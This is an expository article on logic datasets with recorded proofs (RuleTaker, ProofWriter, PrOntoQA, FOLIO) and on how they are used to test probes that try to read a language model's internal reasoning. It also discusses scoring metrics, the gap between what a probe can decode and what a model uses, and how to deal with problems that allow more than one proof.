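# Deduction datasets with known proofs as tests of methods that read a language model's internal reasoning

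## What it means to read a proof out of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given a few facts and rules and a question about them, the model can often give the right answer in one word. Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a network computes while producing its output. Some try to use those numbers to recover the proof behind the answer, that is, which statements the model combined and in what order. They test these reconstructions on deduction datasets, which are collections of logic problems that come with the correct answer and often a correct proof.

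### Facts, rules and proofs

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, give a small example from a dataset called ProofWriter:

- Fact: Erin is cold.
- First rule: If someone is cold then they are rough.
- Second rule: If someone is rough then they are white.
- Query: Erin is white.

The theory is the set of facts and rules in the prompt. The query is the statement whose truth the model must judge from the theory alone, so it does not matter whether cold people really are rough. "Erin is rough" follows from "Erin is cold" by the first rule, and "Erin is white" follows from "Erin is rough" by the second, so the query is true. The gold proof is the derivation stored in the dataset as the answer key. The theory in the original problem had 17 statements, of which the gold proof uses three. The other 14 are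 distractors.

Proof depth is the number of successive rule applications needed to reach the query. "Erin is white" has depth 2 and "Erin is rough" would have depth 1. "Erin is cold" has depth 0 because it is one of the stated facts.

A proof can also be drawn as a tree. In the usual definition, given in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), each node is a statement, each edge applies an inference rule, the root is the conclusion and the leaves are the premises. Researchers differ on which statements become nodes. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) alternates facts with rules and includes every intermediate conclusion, so the Erin proof has five nodes. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) treats rule applications as edges, so the same proof has three nodes ("Erin is cold", "Erin is rough", "Erin is white") and two edges. Hou and colleagues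 include only statements that appear in the prompt. They give each one a height, its level in the tree counted from the starting facts, so the fact has height 0, the first rule height 1 and the second rule height 2.

This choice limits what a reconstruction can show. The version that Hou and colleagues use omits the statement "Erin is rough." A perfect reconstruction of their tree puts the three given statements in the right order, but it doesn't show whether the model ever worked out that Erin is rough.

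Some proofs use a statement more than once, so they are drawn as proof graphs instead of trees. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, "Fiona is green" supports "Fiona is nice" both directly and through a longer chain, from "Fiona is young" to "Fiona is smart" to "Fiona is red."

A theory may not settle every query. Suppose it held only the three Erin statements and the query were "Erin is kind". Under a closed-world reading, whatever the theory cannot prove is false, so "Erin is kind" is false and "Erin is not kind" is true. Under an open-world reading, the answer is "unknown". *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), which introduced the RuleTaker dataset, uses the closed-world reading. Tafjord and colleagues provide versions of their data for both. The choice affects proof recovery because a closed-world "false" may rest on the absence of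 any derivation, in which case there is no chain of steps to find.

### Inside the model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in LLaMA 7B, the model that Hou and colleagues probed on ProofWriter). The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it:

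new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part transforms each position separately. Attention moves information between positions through several units, called heads, that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at the positions it can draw on, and turns the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The head then mixes information from those positions in these proportions. If a head at the end of the Erin prompt put a weight of 0.6 on the word "rough", that word's position would supply 60 percent of the mixture.

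In models that read from left to right, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The last token's hidden state in the last layer determines the next word, which is the answer when a prompt ends with "True or False?"

Attention weights are hard to read as a proof, even though a weight links two positions much as an edge in a proof links two statements. Hou and colleagues note that a prompt of 100 tokens already yields millions of weights in LLaMA, so a researcher has to condense them before comparing them with a three-statement proof. A large weight is also weak evidence of influence. Barez and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

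### Probes and how to score them

The standard tool for reading a property out of a network is a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes as a classifier that predicts the property from the network's internal representations. To build one for proofs, a researcher runs the language model on many problems without changing its weights and stores the attention weights or hidden states. The gold proofs supply the labels. In the Erin problem, three statements are labeled "used" and 14 are labeled "unused". The researcher fits the probe on some of the problems and tests it on the others. A second probe may then predict the height of each used statement, or whether an edge joins two statements.

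Researchers usually keep the probe simple. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Hou and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the stored cases closest to it. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that the representation encodes and one that a probe can merely compute from it, and a simple probe is less likely to confuse the two. The risk of confusion is acute with deduction problems because the prompt contains everything needed to derive the proof, and hidden states carry much of the prompt's wording. A powerful enough probe could recover the wording and solve the logic problem itself.

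A recovery score measures how well the probe's output matches the gold proof, and most such scores build on precision and recall. Suppose a probe marks four of the 17 statements as used: the fact, the first rule and two distractors. Precision is the share of its marks that are correct, 2 out of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the gold proof that it found, 2 out of 3, or 0.67. F1 combines them:

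F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.57 here. Marking every statement as used would raise recall to 1 but cut precision to 3/17, and F1 would drop to 0.30.

Accuracy is a poor measure on such data. The probe just described classifies 14 of the 17 statements correctly, but so does a probe that labels every statement "unused". Macro-averaged F1 gives the two probes different scores because it is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each class, so the small class counts as much as the large one.

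| | Accuracy | F1, "used" | F1, "unused" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that marks four statements | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Probe that marks none | 0.82 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The uninformed probe still scores 0.45, so a macro F1 means little unless it is compared with an uninformed probe's score on the same data.

Zhong and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to edges. If a reconstruction of the Erin graph contains both correct edges plus a false one directly from "Erin is cold" to "Erin is white", its precision is 0.67, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.80. Tafjord and colleagues use a stricter rule for the proofs that their own system writes out, giving zero to any proof that does not exactly match a gold proof.

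### Why a correct answer is not enough

This effort is necessary because a right answer does not show that the model reasoned its way there. A model could answer "true" to the Erin query because "white" appears as the conclusion of some rule, without checking that the rule applies to Erin. Clark and colleagues trained a transformer to 99 percent accuracy on problems of this kind, but explicitly left open whether it was "reasoning" or what that would mean in a neural network.

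Later work supports their caution. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) collects several studies in which models reached correct answers with faulty support. One of them, from 2023, concluded that BERT, an early transformer, had learned statistical features of logic problems instead of the reasoning function. In another, Mahdavi and colleagues checked solutions to 455 olympiad mathematics problems by hand. When OpenAI's o1 gave a correct final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5 percent of the time, and for DeepSeek R1 the figure was zero. Newer models are far better at mathematics, but checking only their final answers still doesn't test whether their arguments are correct, even when accuracy is high.

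Reading the model's written explanation does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a ProofWriter problem on which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both reached the right conclusion. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's explanation used unsupported information in two steps and contradicted the premises in a third. The model may have been right by luck, or it may have reached the answer in a way the explanation does not show. A flawless explanation would leave the same doubt, since a model can write one after reaching its answer.

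Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with a probe's output. The best available substitute is a problem whose logical structure is already recorded, and RuleTaker, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and FOLIO provide such problems. However, the gold proof describes the problem, and researchers still have to establish whether it also describes the model's reasoning.

### Decodable, computed, used

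Papers on this subject tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the proof is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's internals. The second is that the model computed the proof, which for Erin means that the network derived "Erin is rough" and then derived "Erin is white" from it. The third is that the model used the derivation, so its answer would have changed if the derivation had reached a different result.

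Each claim can hold without the next. A model that answers "true" because "white" ends a rule may derive nothing, yet its hidden states may still carry enough of the prompt for a probe to decode the proof. Another model might derive "Erin is rough" in its middle layers and still take its answer from the shortcut. Hou and colleagues suggest, based on proof trees recovered from attention, that the model reasons in multiple steps in many cases. This inference from the first claim to the second needs separate evidence.

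There is a well-documented gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth from the hidden states, yet deleting the directions that encoded it barely affected performance. Blocking the single attention link from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Further tests suggest that the decoded quantities still help to set the attention weights. The models also had only two layers with one head each. Deduction requires combining several pieces of information, and Sharma and colleagues expect that tasks of this kind could show a smaller gap.

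Larger models show a similar pattern. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were decodable in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the decoded directions only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found no correlation in BERT between how well a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to the task. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer representations that changed the model's answer when swapped, even though probes recovered little from them, so a low recovery score doesn't prove that the structure is missing.

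To test for use, a researcher has to change something inside the model. In amnesic probing, the method that Elazar and colleagues introduced, the researcher removes from the hidden state *h* the part that lies along the probe's direction *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

The model then continues from *h*′. If deleting the trace of "Erin is rough" changes the answer from true to false, the trace probably affected the answer, though the deletion may have damaged other information. If the answer stays the same, there may be a second copy elsewhere in the model. Activation patching instead copies the relevant part of a hidden state from one run into another, for instance from the Erin prompt into a version in which Erin is not cold, to test whether the answer moves towards "true".

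Interventions of this kind come late because they can only test a structure that an investigator has already recovered and has reason to trust. The investigator first chooses a dataset whose logic and recorded proofs suit the question, then checks that the problem requires the recorded proof. Even the Erin query can be solved another way, by merging the two rules and then applying the result to Erin. It makes sense to read a proof out of the model and score it only after this check. The score must then hold up against simple baselines and probes given only shared words, and it must also hold up when the proof templates change and the distractors get harder. The results that pass these tests are the evidence for deciding whether the proof was decodable, computed or used.

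## How RuleTaker, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and FOLIO are built

Computer programs generated the problems in RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. Each program composes a problem in logical notation, works out the answer and translates the problem into English. For FOLIO, people wrote the problems in English and then added the logical notation. The three generated datasets come with proofs largely because a program that derives an answer can store the derivation with almost no extra work. FOLIO has no proofs, largely because a person can label a conclusion "true" without writing one out.

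### RuleTaker

To make a RuleTaker problem, the program of Clark and colleagues first samples a theory of up to 16 facts and nine rules. In half of the problems the facts give attributes to people ("Bob is big"). The other half are about animals and also include relations ("The rabbit eats the bald eagle"). A rule has one or two conditions and a conclusion, for example:

is(X, young) ∧ is(X, round) → is(X, kind)

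Here X stands for any individual and ∧ means "and". The program draws names and attributes at random from short lists, so real-world knowledge doesn't help with the answer. Half the problems also contain negated statements.

The program then derives everything that follows from the theory. It applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusion to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new appears, recording every proof of every derived fact. If the program finds no derived fact deep enough for the collection it is filling, it discards the theory and samples another.

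RuleTaker uses negation as failure, so "not abnormal" holds whenever the program cannot prove "abnormal". Clark and colleagues use a well-known puzzle about birds as an extra test. One of its rules is "If someone is a bird and not abnormal then they can fly." Arthur is a bird and nothing in the theory makes him abnormal, so Arthur can fly. Part of this proof is the failed search for a proof that Arthur is abnormal, and no sentence in the prompt corresponds to it. The program also tries to reject theories with circular negation. For example, if Bob is green whenever he is not nice, and nice whenever he is not green, either attribute could be the true one.

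The program then generates the queries. For each depth from 0 to the collection's maximum, it picks one proved fact as a true query and makes a false query by negating a fact proved at the same depth. It then adds an equal number of queries from facts that it could not prove. It leaves half of these unchanged and labels them "false", then negates the other half and labels them "true". A theory with maximum depth *d* therefore yields up to 4(*d* + 1) queries, or 24 for depth 5, split evenly between the two labels. Up to half of the queries have no derivation for their answer, including some labeled "true".

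Many facts have more than one proof, and the recorded depth is that of the shallowest. A query marked as depth 2 may also have a proof of depth 4, and a language model may use the longer one. For an unproved query, the recorded depth is how far the failed search went, so it shouldn't be averaged with the depths of proved queries.

Finally, the program puts the theory into English with three sentence templates. One of the published problems has ten facts and four rules:

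- Facts about Alan: he is blue, rough and young.
- Facts about Bob: he is big and round.
- Facts about Charlie: he is big, blue and green.
- Facts about Dave: he is green and rough.
- First rule: Big people are rough.
- Second rule: If someone is young and round then they are kind.
- Third rule: If someone is round and big then they are blue.
- Fourth rule: All rough people are green.
- Query: Bob is green.

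(In the original, each fact is a separate sentence.) Bob is big, so he is rough by the first rule and green by the fourth. The query is true at depth 2, and the proof uses three of the 14 statements. "Bob is kind" is false only because nothing in the theory establishes that Bob is young.

Clark and colleagues released five collections of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. They also produced ParaRules, a version in more natural language with 40,000 questions on about 2,000 theories. Crowdworkers rewrote the rules one at a time but combined all the facts about each person into a single passage. For example, "Alan is blue", "Alan is rough" and "Alan is young" might become a passage saying that he is "on the young side, but rough" and often feels blue.

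The paraphrases make the text more realistic but the answer key less precise. When one sentence states three facts, a probe can identify the right sentence without identifying which fact is relevant. Some paraphrases also don't fully imply the original statement. For example, one ParaRules theory says Charlie "has green teeth" in place of "Charlie is green", and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the inference is not strictly justified.

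### ProofWriter

ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues, keeps RuleTaker's design and fixes some flaws in its theories with negation. Some of these theories contained negated facts, which add nothing when everything unproved already counts as false. Others had rules such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", where the theory alone does not settle who "someone" might be. A few had circular negation because of a bug. ProofWriter has a closed-world version, with new theories that avoid these problems, and a separate open-world version. Each version has about 500,000 questions, divided by depth into five collections, as in RuleTaker.

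In the open-world version, a negative statement has to be given or derived. The theories with negation also differ between the two versions, so a model's closed-world and open-world scores can differ because of the theories as well as because of how "not" is interpreted.

ProofWriter's main advantage for probing is the detail of its recorded proofs. The page on which Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) released the data has a complete open-world problem with seven facts and three rules. Its proof uses these statements:

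- First fact: The cow is big.
- Second rule: If the cow chases the dog then the cow sees the rabbit.
- Third rule: If something is big then it chases the dog.
- Query: The cow sees the rabbit.

With the file's notation put into words, the proof reads:

first fact → third rule → "The cow chases the dog" → second rule → "The cow sees the rabbit"

The theory does not contain the statement "The cow chases the dog", but the file records it as a step in the proof, so a researcher can look for it in the model's hidden states.

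Rules with two conditions produce proofs that branch. In another ProofWriter problem, Charlie is quiet if he is both big and young. The theory includes the fact that he is big, but the proof has to derive that he is young in two steps, from blue to kind and from kind to young. A correct reconstruction has to join a branch of length zero to a branch of length two. This structure is harder to imitate with a simple ordering of sentences than a single chain is.

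Tafjord and colleagues store every proof of each provable answer, and some questions in the depth-5 collection have more than 3,000 proofs. A researcher who wants a single gold proof therefore has to choose one. Tafjord and colleagues picked one of the shortest at random when they trained their own proof-writing system. Researchers also need to audit the chosen proof for steps that the problem does not require.

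Three features of the files can distort a probe study if a researcher overlooks them:

- **Questions without a proof.** In the test portion of the depth-5 collection, about 8,000 of 20,000 questions have "None" in place of a proof. Scores for proof recovery should leave these out or report them separately.
- **Labels that shift with depth.** Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, found that "unknown" makes up 69 percent of the open-world answers at depth 0 but only 3 percent at depth 5. They drew equal numbers of each label at every depth. Without this step, a change in the mix of answers can look like an effect of depth.
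- **Shared theories.** The closed-world depth-5 collection has 100,030 questions on only 4,935 theories, or about 20 per theory. A researcher who splits the data by question will train and test the probe on the same texts. The split has to be by theory.

Sentence order matters too, because if facts always came before rules, a probe could tell height 0 from the greater heights by position alone. The published material is inconsistent about the order. Clark and colleagues define a RuleTaker prompt as facts followed by rules, but only some of their examples follow that order, and others mix the two. The ProofWriter release page lists all the facts first, but the inputs that Tafjord and colleagues show for their own system mix facts and rules. In one theory of 20 sentences, the 11 facts are spread between positions 1 and 18, with the nine rules among and after them.

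So neither dataset has a fixed sentence order in the text a model reads. ProofWriter's example labels facts and rules separately, and whoever assembles the prompt decides how to arrange them. Reshuffling the sentences for each problem removes the cue, and a study should state which order it used.

### PrOntoQA

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) wanted problems with exactly one proof, written in sentences simple enough for a program to parse. Their generator starts from an ontology, a hierarchy of categories such as cats, carnivores and mammals. They restrict the hierarchy to a single chain of three to ten categories, in which each category belongs to the next and may have a property of its own.

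The generator picks a starting category at random and places an individual in it. It then climbs the chain until it has taken the required number of steps, or hops. Each hop is an application of modus ponens, which in this setting takes the form:

from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)), conclude g(a)

The symbol ∀ means "for all". If Alex is a zumpus and all zumpuses are tumpuses, then Alex is a tumpus. A small grammar turns each formula into a sentence. The program then asks about either the final conclusion or its negation, with equal probability. So whenever the answer is "false", the opposite statement can be proved, which isn't the case for many "false" answers in RuleTaker.

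Most uses of PrOntoQA rely on fictional ontologies, which use invented words such as "zumpus". Saparov and He also generate "true" ontologies, which agree with the real world, and "false" ones, which use real words in statements such as "All mammals are cats." They tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, on all three. It did much better with the true ontologies, and its accuracy there did not fall when the proofs grew from three hops to five. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge that let the model skip steps. With such knowledge, a model can get from "cat" to "mammal" without passing through "carnivore", so true ontologies are a poor choice for a study that scores a model against the full chain.

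One of their five-hop problems consists of 18 sentences followed by the query "Alex is hot." The proof uses six of the sentences:

| Position in the text | Statement | Height in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Alex is a zumpus. | 0 |
| 12 | Zumpuses are tumpuses. | 1 |
| 9 | Tumpuses are wumpuses. | 2 |
| 7 | Wumpuses are impuses. | 3 |
| 5 | Every impus is a dumpus. | 4 |
| 4 | Every dumpus is not hot. | 5 |

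Alex is not hot, so the answer is "false". The generator also adds the distractor "Every yumpus is hot" so that the word "hot" does not reveal the answer. The other 11 sentences extend the chain in both directions or assign properties that the proof does not use.

The first column of the table falls steadily as the last column rises. Saparov and He generate the sentences in one of two orders. The top-down order, used here, starts with the most general categories, so the rules appear in the reverse of the order the proof uses them. In the bottom-up order, the rules appear in the same sequence as the proof steps. With either order, a probe given only the position of each sentence can put the used rules in perfect order. The starting fact also comes just before the query in the published examples. Shuffling the sentences is therefore even more important for PrOntoQA than for ProofWriter.

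The original experiments used one, three and five hops. Huang and colleagues, who needed longer proofs, report that the released data stops at four to five hops and that its generator cannot go further. The generator samples a random ontology from only 17 category names and then takes a random walk through it. They replaced this procedure with a chain of exactly *k* + 1 categories for a proof of *k* steps, and enlarged the vocabulary to 624 names and 274 adjectives. Their set has 500 problems at each of eight depths from 1 to 64. A separate solver checked the label, proof depth and consistency of every problem's theory.

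PrOntoQA-OOD, a 2023 extension of PrOntoQA by Saparov and other researchers, is a harder test because it adds deduction rules that longer chains alone would not introduce, including proof by cases and proof by contradiction. In both, the reasoner makes a temporary assumption and later drops it. A tree that contains only the given statements cannot represent that assumption, so the answer key must also record temporary assumptions.

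### FOLIO

Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) built *FOLIO* to provide problems with natural language and more varied logic. The dataset has 487 "stories", each a short set of premises, and about 1,430 conclusions labeled true, false or unknown. Computer science students and researchers wrote them, and the project took 980 hours of work. Han and colleagues count a vocabulary of 4,351 words in FOLIO, compared with 101 for RuleTaker and ProofWriter.

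The writers wrote 304 of the stories from scratch, using random Wikipedia articles as inspiration. For the other 183, a program first combined valid syllogisms into an abstract template. A syllogism draws one conclusion from two premises, and the conclusion of each became a premise of the next. The writers then replaced the abstract categories with real ones and rewrote the result in ordinary English. Conclusions in these template-based stories typically need five to eight premises, compared with one to five in the others.

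Every sentence in FOLIO comes with a formula in first-order logic, a notation with "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists". Reviewers compared the formulas with the English and added common-sense premises that people usually leave unsaid, for example, that if place A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. A theorem prover then checked that the formulas were well formed and that the labels followed from the formulas. The prover checks only the formulas, so it cannot detect one that misrepresents its sentence.

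A story about wild turkeys shows how the reasoning differs from that in the generated datasets. The first premise lists six types of wild turkey, which the formula expresses roughly as follows:

∀x (WildTurkey(x) → Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Goulds(x) ∨ Merriams(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x))

The symbol ∨ means "or". The remaining premises state that Tom is a wild turkey and rule out every type except the last, so Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey. The conclusion "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown because the premises never mention Joey. To reach the conclusion about Tom, a reasoner has to combine all the premises and eliminate five options. The order of elimination is largely arbitrary, so a probe for node height would have little to detect.

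FOLIO's depth figures are not comparable with those of the other datasets either. Han and colleagues report depths from 0 to 7, with 28.7 percent of problems at five or more. But the depth ranges they list for the two kinds of story match the number of premises needed, which suggests that they count premises rather than successive rule applications. The turkey problem is deep by that count, although it contains no long chain.

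FOLIO's original release supplies premises, conclusions, formulas and labels, but no proof trees. Saparov and He gave the lack of easily parsed proofs as one reason for building PrOntoQA. *P-FOLIO* (2024) fills part of the gap with reasoning chains that people wrote for FOLIO problems. As *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) explains, each step has a conclusion and a set of cited premises, so a researcher can turn the chain into a graph. The steps are in ordinary English without formulas, so someone has to formalize them before a prover can check their validity.

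*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports syntactic errors, such as mismatched parentheses and misspelled symbols, in 10.5 percent of the FOLIO problems examined. In FOLIO's validation set, 17 labels, or about 8.4 percent, were inconsistent with the formulas. The corrected version includes new formulas and explains each change. Studies that use the validation set should use this version, because a model that reasons correctly could still lose about eight points of accuracy on the original. In 9.1 percent of cases, the two annotators disagreed about whether the original formula was correct, so some judgments about meaning remain debatable.

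### How well current models do

Recent studies have tested models on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO both with and without an instruction to reason in writing. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) covers five recent models, mostly fast and inexpensive ones. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) both tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent without written reasoning, then with it.

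| Model | Study | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | Canoğlu and Qara | 100 / 100 | 96.4 / 96.0 | 79.1 / 76.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Canoğlu and Qara | 100 / 100 | 92.9 / 93.8 | 85.2 / 83.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Canoğlu and Qara | 100 / 99.5 | 89.8 / 87.1 | 84.6 / 82.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | Canoğlu and Qara | 100 / 100 | 83.6 / 85.3 | 84.1 / 85.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Canoğlu and Qara | 76.0 / 98.0 | 53.3 / 72.9 | 67.0 / 76.9 |
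| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 55.2 / 67.6 | 44.2 / 55.2 | 60.8 / 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Xu and colleagues | 57.2 / 95.3 | 37.8 / 59.8 | 32.4 / 48.0 |

PrOntoQA is essentially solved, and the better models come close to solving ProofWriter. FOLIO is harder, although label errors may account for some of the gap. Canoğlu and Qara reached a mean of 88.4 percent on FOLIO by having a theorem prover check and complete the models' proofs. The strongest models of late 2026 are not in the table and probably score higher.

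Test conditions affect scores a lot, as the two rows for Qwen2.5-7B show. With written reasoning, the model gets 67.6 percent of PrOntoQA problems right in one study and 95.3 percent in the other. Xu and colleagues report 7.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 on PrOntoQA without written reasoning, where random guessing would give about 50. A score that far below chance on true-or-false questions more likely comes from a problem with the answer format than from a failure of logic.

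For someone who wants to rank models, a dataset on which everyone scores 100 percent is useless. For a probe study, high accuracy is an advantage. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the problems and guesses among *c* labels on the rest. Its accuracy is then:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *c*

Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B, when answering directly, scored 53.1 percent on their extended PrOntoQA. With two labels, this gives a *k* of about 0.06, so roughly 88 percent of the correct answers would be lucky guesses. A probe might still recover the gold proof from such a model, but it would be recovering structure from the prompt, since the model does almost no successful deduction. GPT-5 Nano scored 96.4 percent on three-label ProofWriter, so fewer than 2 percent of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Under this formula, answers reached by a shortcut still count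 as knowledge.

However, the accuracy has to come from direct answers, given without written reasoning. Once a model has written "Alex is a tumpus", its later hidden states can pick up that step from the text, so a probe could detect the written step instead of internal reasoning. Some recent models also generate reasoning that the user does not see, even before a one-word answer. The public can use GPT-5 Nano, Gemini and Grok only through services that do not expose attention weights or hidden states.

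Small open models do poorly when they answer directly. Qwen3-1.7B scores 40.3 percent on open-world ProofWriter, where guessing gives 33.3, and 67.8 percent on RuleTaker, where guessing gives about 50. The usual remedy is to train the model on the task. Huang and colleagues raised the ProofWriter score to 54.9 percent by training on synthetic proofs of increasing difficulty, although training on general instructions alone raised it to 47.8.

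Training directly on RuleTaker works far better. Clark and colleagues trained one copy of the transformer RoBERTa on problems of every depth and another only on queries that repeat a stated fact. On depth-5 problems, the first copy scored 99.8 percent and the second scored 11.2 percent, because it had learned to answer "false" to anything not stated outright. If a probe recovered depth-5 proofs equally well from both copies, its score would hardly be evidence of deduction.

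### Which dataset for which probe

| | RuleTaker | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 500,000 questions, plus 40,000 in ParaRules | About 500,000 questions in each version | Generated as needed | About 1,430 conclusions from 487 stories |
| Labels | True, false | True, false; also unknown in the open-world version | True, false | True, false, unknown |
| Depth | 0–5 | 0–5 | 1, 3 or 5; up to 64 in the 2026 extension | 0–7, apparently counted in premises |
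| Rules | One or two conditions, with negation | One or two conditions, with negation | One condition; more forms in PrOntoQA-OOD | Full first-order logic |
| Recorded proofs | All proofs of provable facts | All proofs, with intermediate conclusions | One, with intermediate conclusions | None; P-FOLIO adds human-written steps |
| Language | Templates; paraphrases in ParaRules | Templates; paraphrases in its ParaRules version | Templates with invented words | Written by people |

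ProofWriter is the best default for a probe that predicts which statements a model used, their height in the proof, or how they connect. It has enough problems to train on, and its proofs branch. The open-world version is the safer choice because no proof step relies on failing to find another proof. A researcher should score only the provable questions, and might start with those that have a single proof. The original RuleTaker is now mainly useful for comparison with older results.

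PrOntoQA suits probes that look for intermediate conclusions in the hidden states, because each step adds one new category and, when the words are invented, the model cannot have learned the answer in training. It also gives the finest control over proof length, so it is the natural choice for finding the layer where each step appears. But its proofs are all single chains, so good results on them don't show that a probe can recover a branching structure.

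FOLIO is too small to train most probes and has no reference proofs of its own. It is best used as a final test for a method that already works on generated problems. That test should use the P-FOLIO steps as the reference proofs, and the corrected formulas and labels instead of the originals. ParaRules is a useful intermediate test because it changes the wording while keeping RuleTaker's logic. If a probe's score drops sharply between ProofWriter and ParaRules, the probe was probably relying on the sentence templates, though part of the drop may come from the fact groups in ParaRules, which make the task harder.

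## Checking that the recorded proof is the one the problem requires

The recorded proof is one valid derivation of the answer, but a language model may reach the same answer by a different one. A probe that read the model's reasoning perfectly would then score badly, because it would be graded against a proof the model did not use. A researcher therefore has to find out how many proofs each problem allows before scoring a probe.

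### Two proofs from the same three statements

Even the short Erin problem allows two. Its gold proof applies the rules to Erin one at a time, by way of "Erin is rough". Hou and colleagues point out that a reasoner could merge the rules first:

- Cold people are rough and rough people are white, so cold people are white.
- Erin is cold and cold people are white, so Erin is white.

Both proofs take two steps and use the same three statements, so the difference doesn't affect the score of a probe that only predicts which statements the model used. It does affect a probe for height. The gold proof runs from the fact through the first rule to the second, but Hou and colleagues order the merged proof as first rule, second rule, fact, which changes all three heights. A probe that correctly detected merging would therefore be marked wrong on every height when scored against the gold proof. A search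 for the intermediate conclusion "Erin is rough" would also fail, because the merged proof contains "Cold people are white" instead.

Hou and colleagues say they do not know which route the model takes. Sentence order may affect the route. If both rules come before the fact, a model that reads from left to right could already have the merged rule in its hidden states when it reaches "Erin is cold". The published PrOntoQA examples put the rules before the fact, so merging is possible there.

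### Discarding the ambiguous problems

Hou and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by cleaning the data. Because ProofWriter's deeper collections also contain shallow questions, they sorted the questions again by the depth of each question's own proof tree. They then removed questions with more than one recorded proof, questions whose proofs contained loops, and a few with the wrong depth, such as a "depth 5" proof with only four nodes. These questions remained:

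| Depth | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84,568 | 12,227 | 24,270 |
| 1 | 41,718 | 6,101 | 12,044 |
| 2 | 25,021 | 3,712 | 7,215 |
| 3 | 14,042 | 2,079 | 4,132 |
| 4 | 6,078 | 891 | 1,765 |
| 5 | 5,998 | 874 | 1,756 |

Finally, they dropped every question deeper than 1, which left 180,928 of the 254,491 questions, or about 70 percent. A depth-1 proof applies only one rule, so there is nothing to merge.

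With this solution, none of the remaining problems can test whether a probe recovers the order of two rule applications. Two-thirds of them have depth 0, so their proofs have no steps. At depth 1, the facts have height 0 and the only rule has height 1, so predicting heights amounts to telling facts from rules.

Removing questions with several recorded proofs also changes the mix of problems, because such questions are more common at greater depths. According to counts in *multiPRover* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021), the filter would remove 7.2 percent of depth-0 questions, 15.7 percent of depth-2 questions and 23.1 percent of depth-5 questions from the test portion of RuleTaker's depth-5 collection. It would remove some depth-0 questions because even a stated fact can have a second, longer proof.

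Zhong and colleagues kept deeper ProofWriter problems and built one graph from each question's proof. That lets them study chains and branches, but an edge from a different valid proof counts as an error in their scores.

### Finding the steps that every proof needs

Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, offer a way to keep deep problems and measure their ambiguity. They compare the proof that a generator planted in a problem with what all of the problem's proofs have in common.

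Their definitions require separating two meanings of "rule". "If someone is cold then they are rough" is a rule in the theory, and therefore one of the premises. An inference rule is a general pattern for drawing conclusions, such as the modus ponens behind each PrOntoQA hop. A step is one application of an inference rule to particular statements. For a stated set of inference rules:

- A mandatory step is a step that occurs in every proof of the query.
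- The smallest proof is the one with the fewest steps.

A minimal premise set is a set of premises that establishes the answer but no longer does if any one is removed. This definition doesn't depend on the inference rules.

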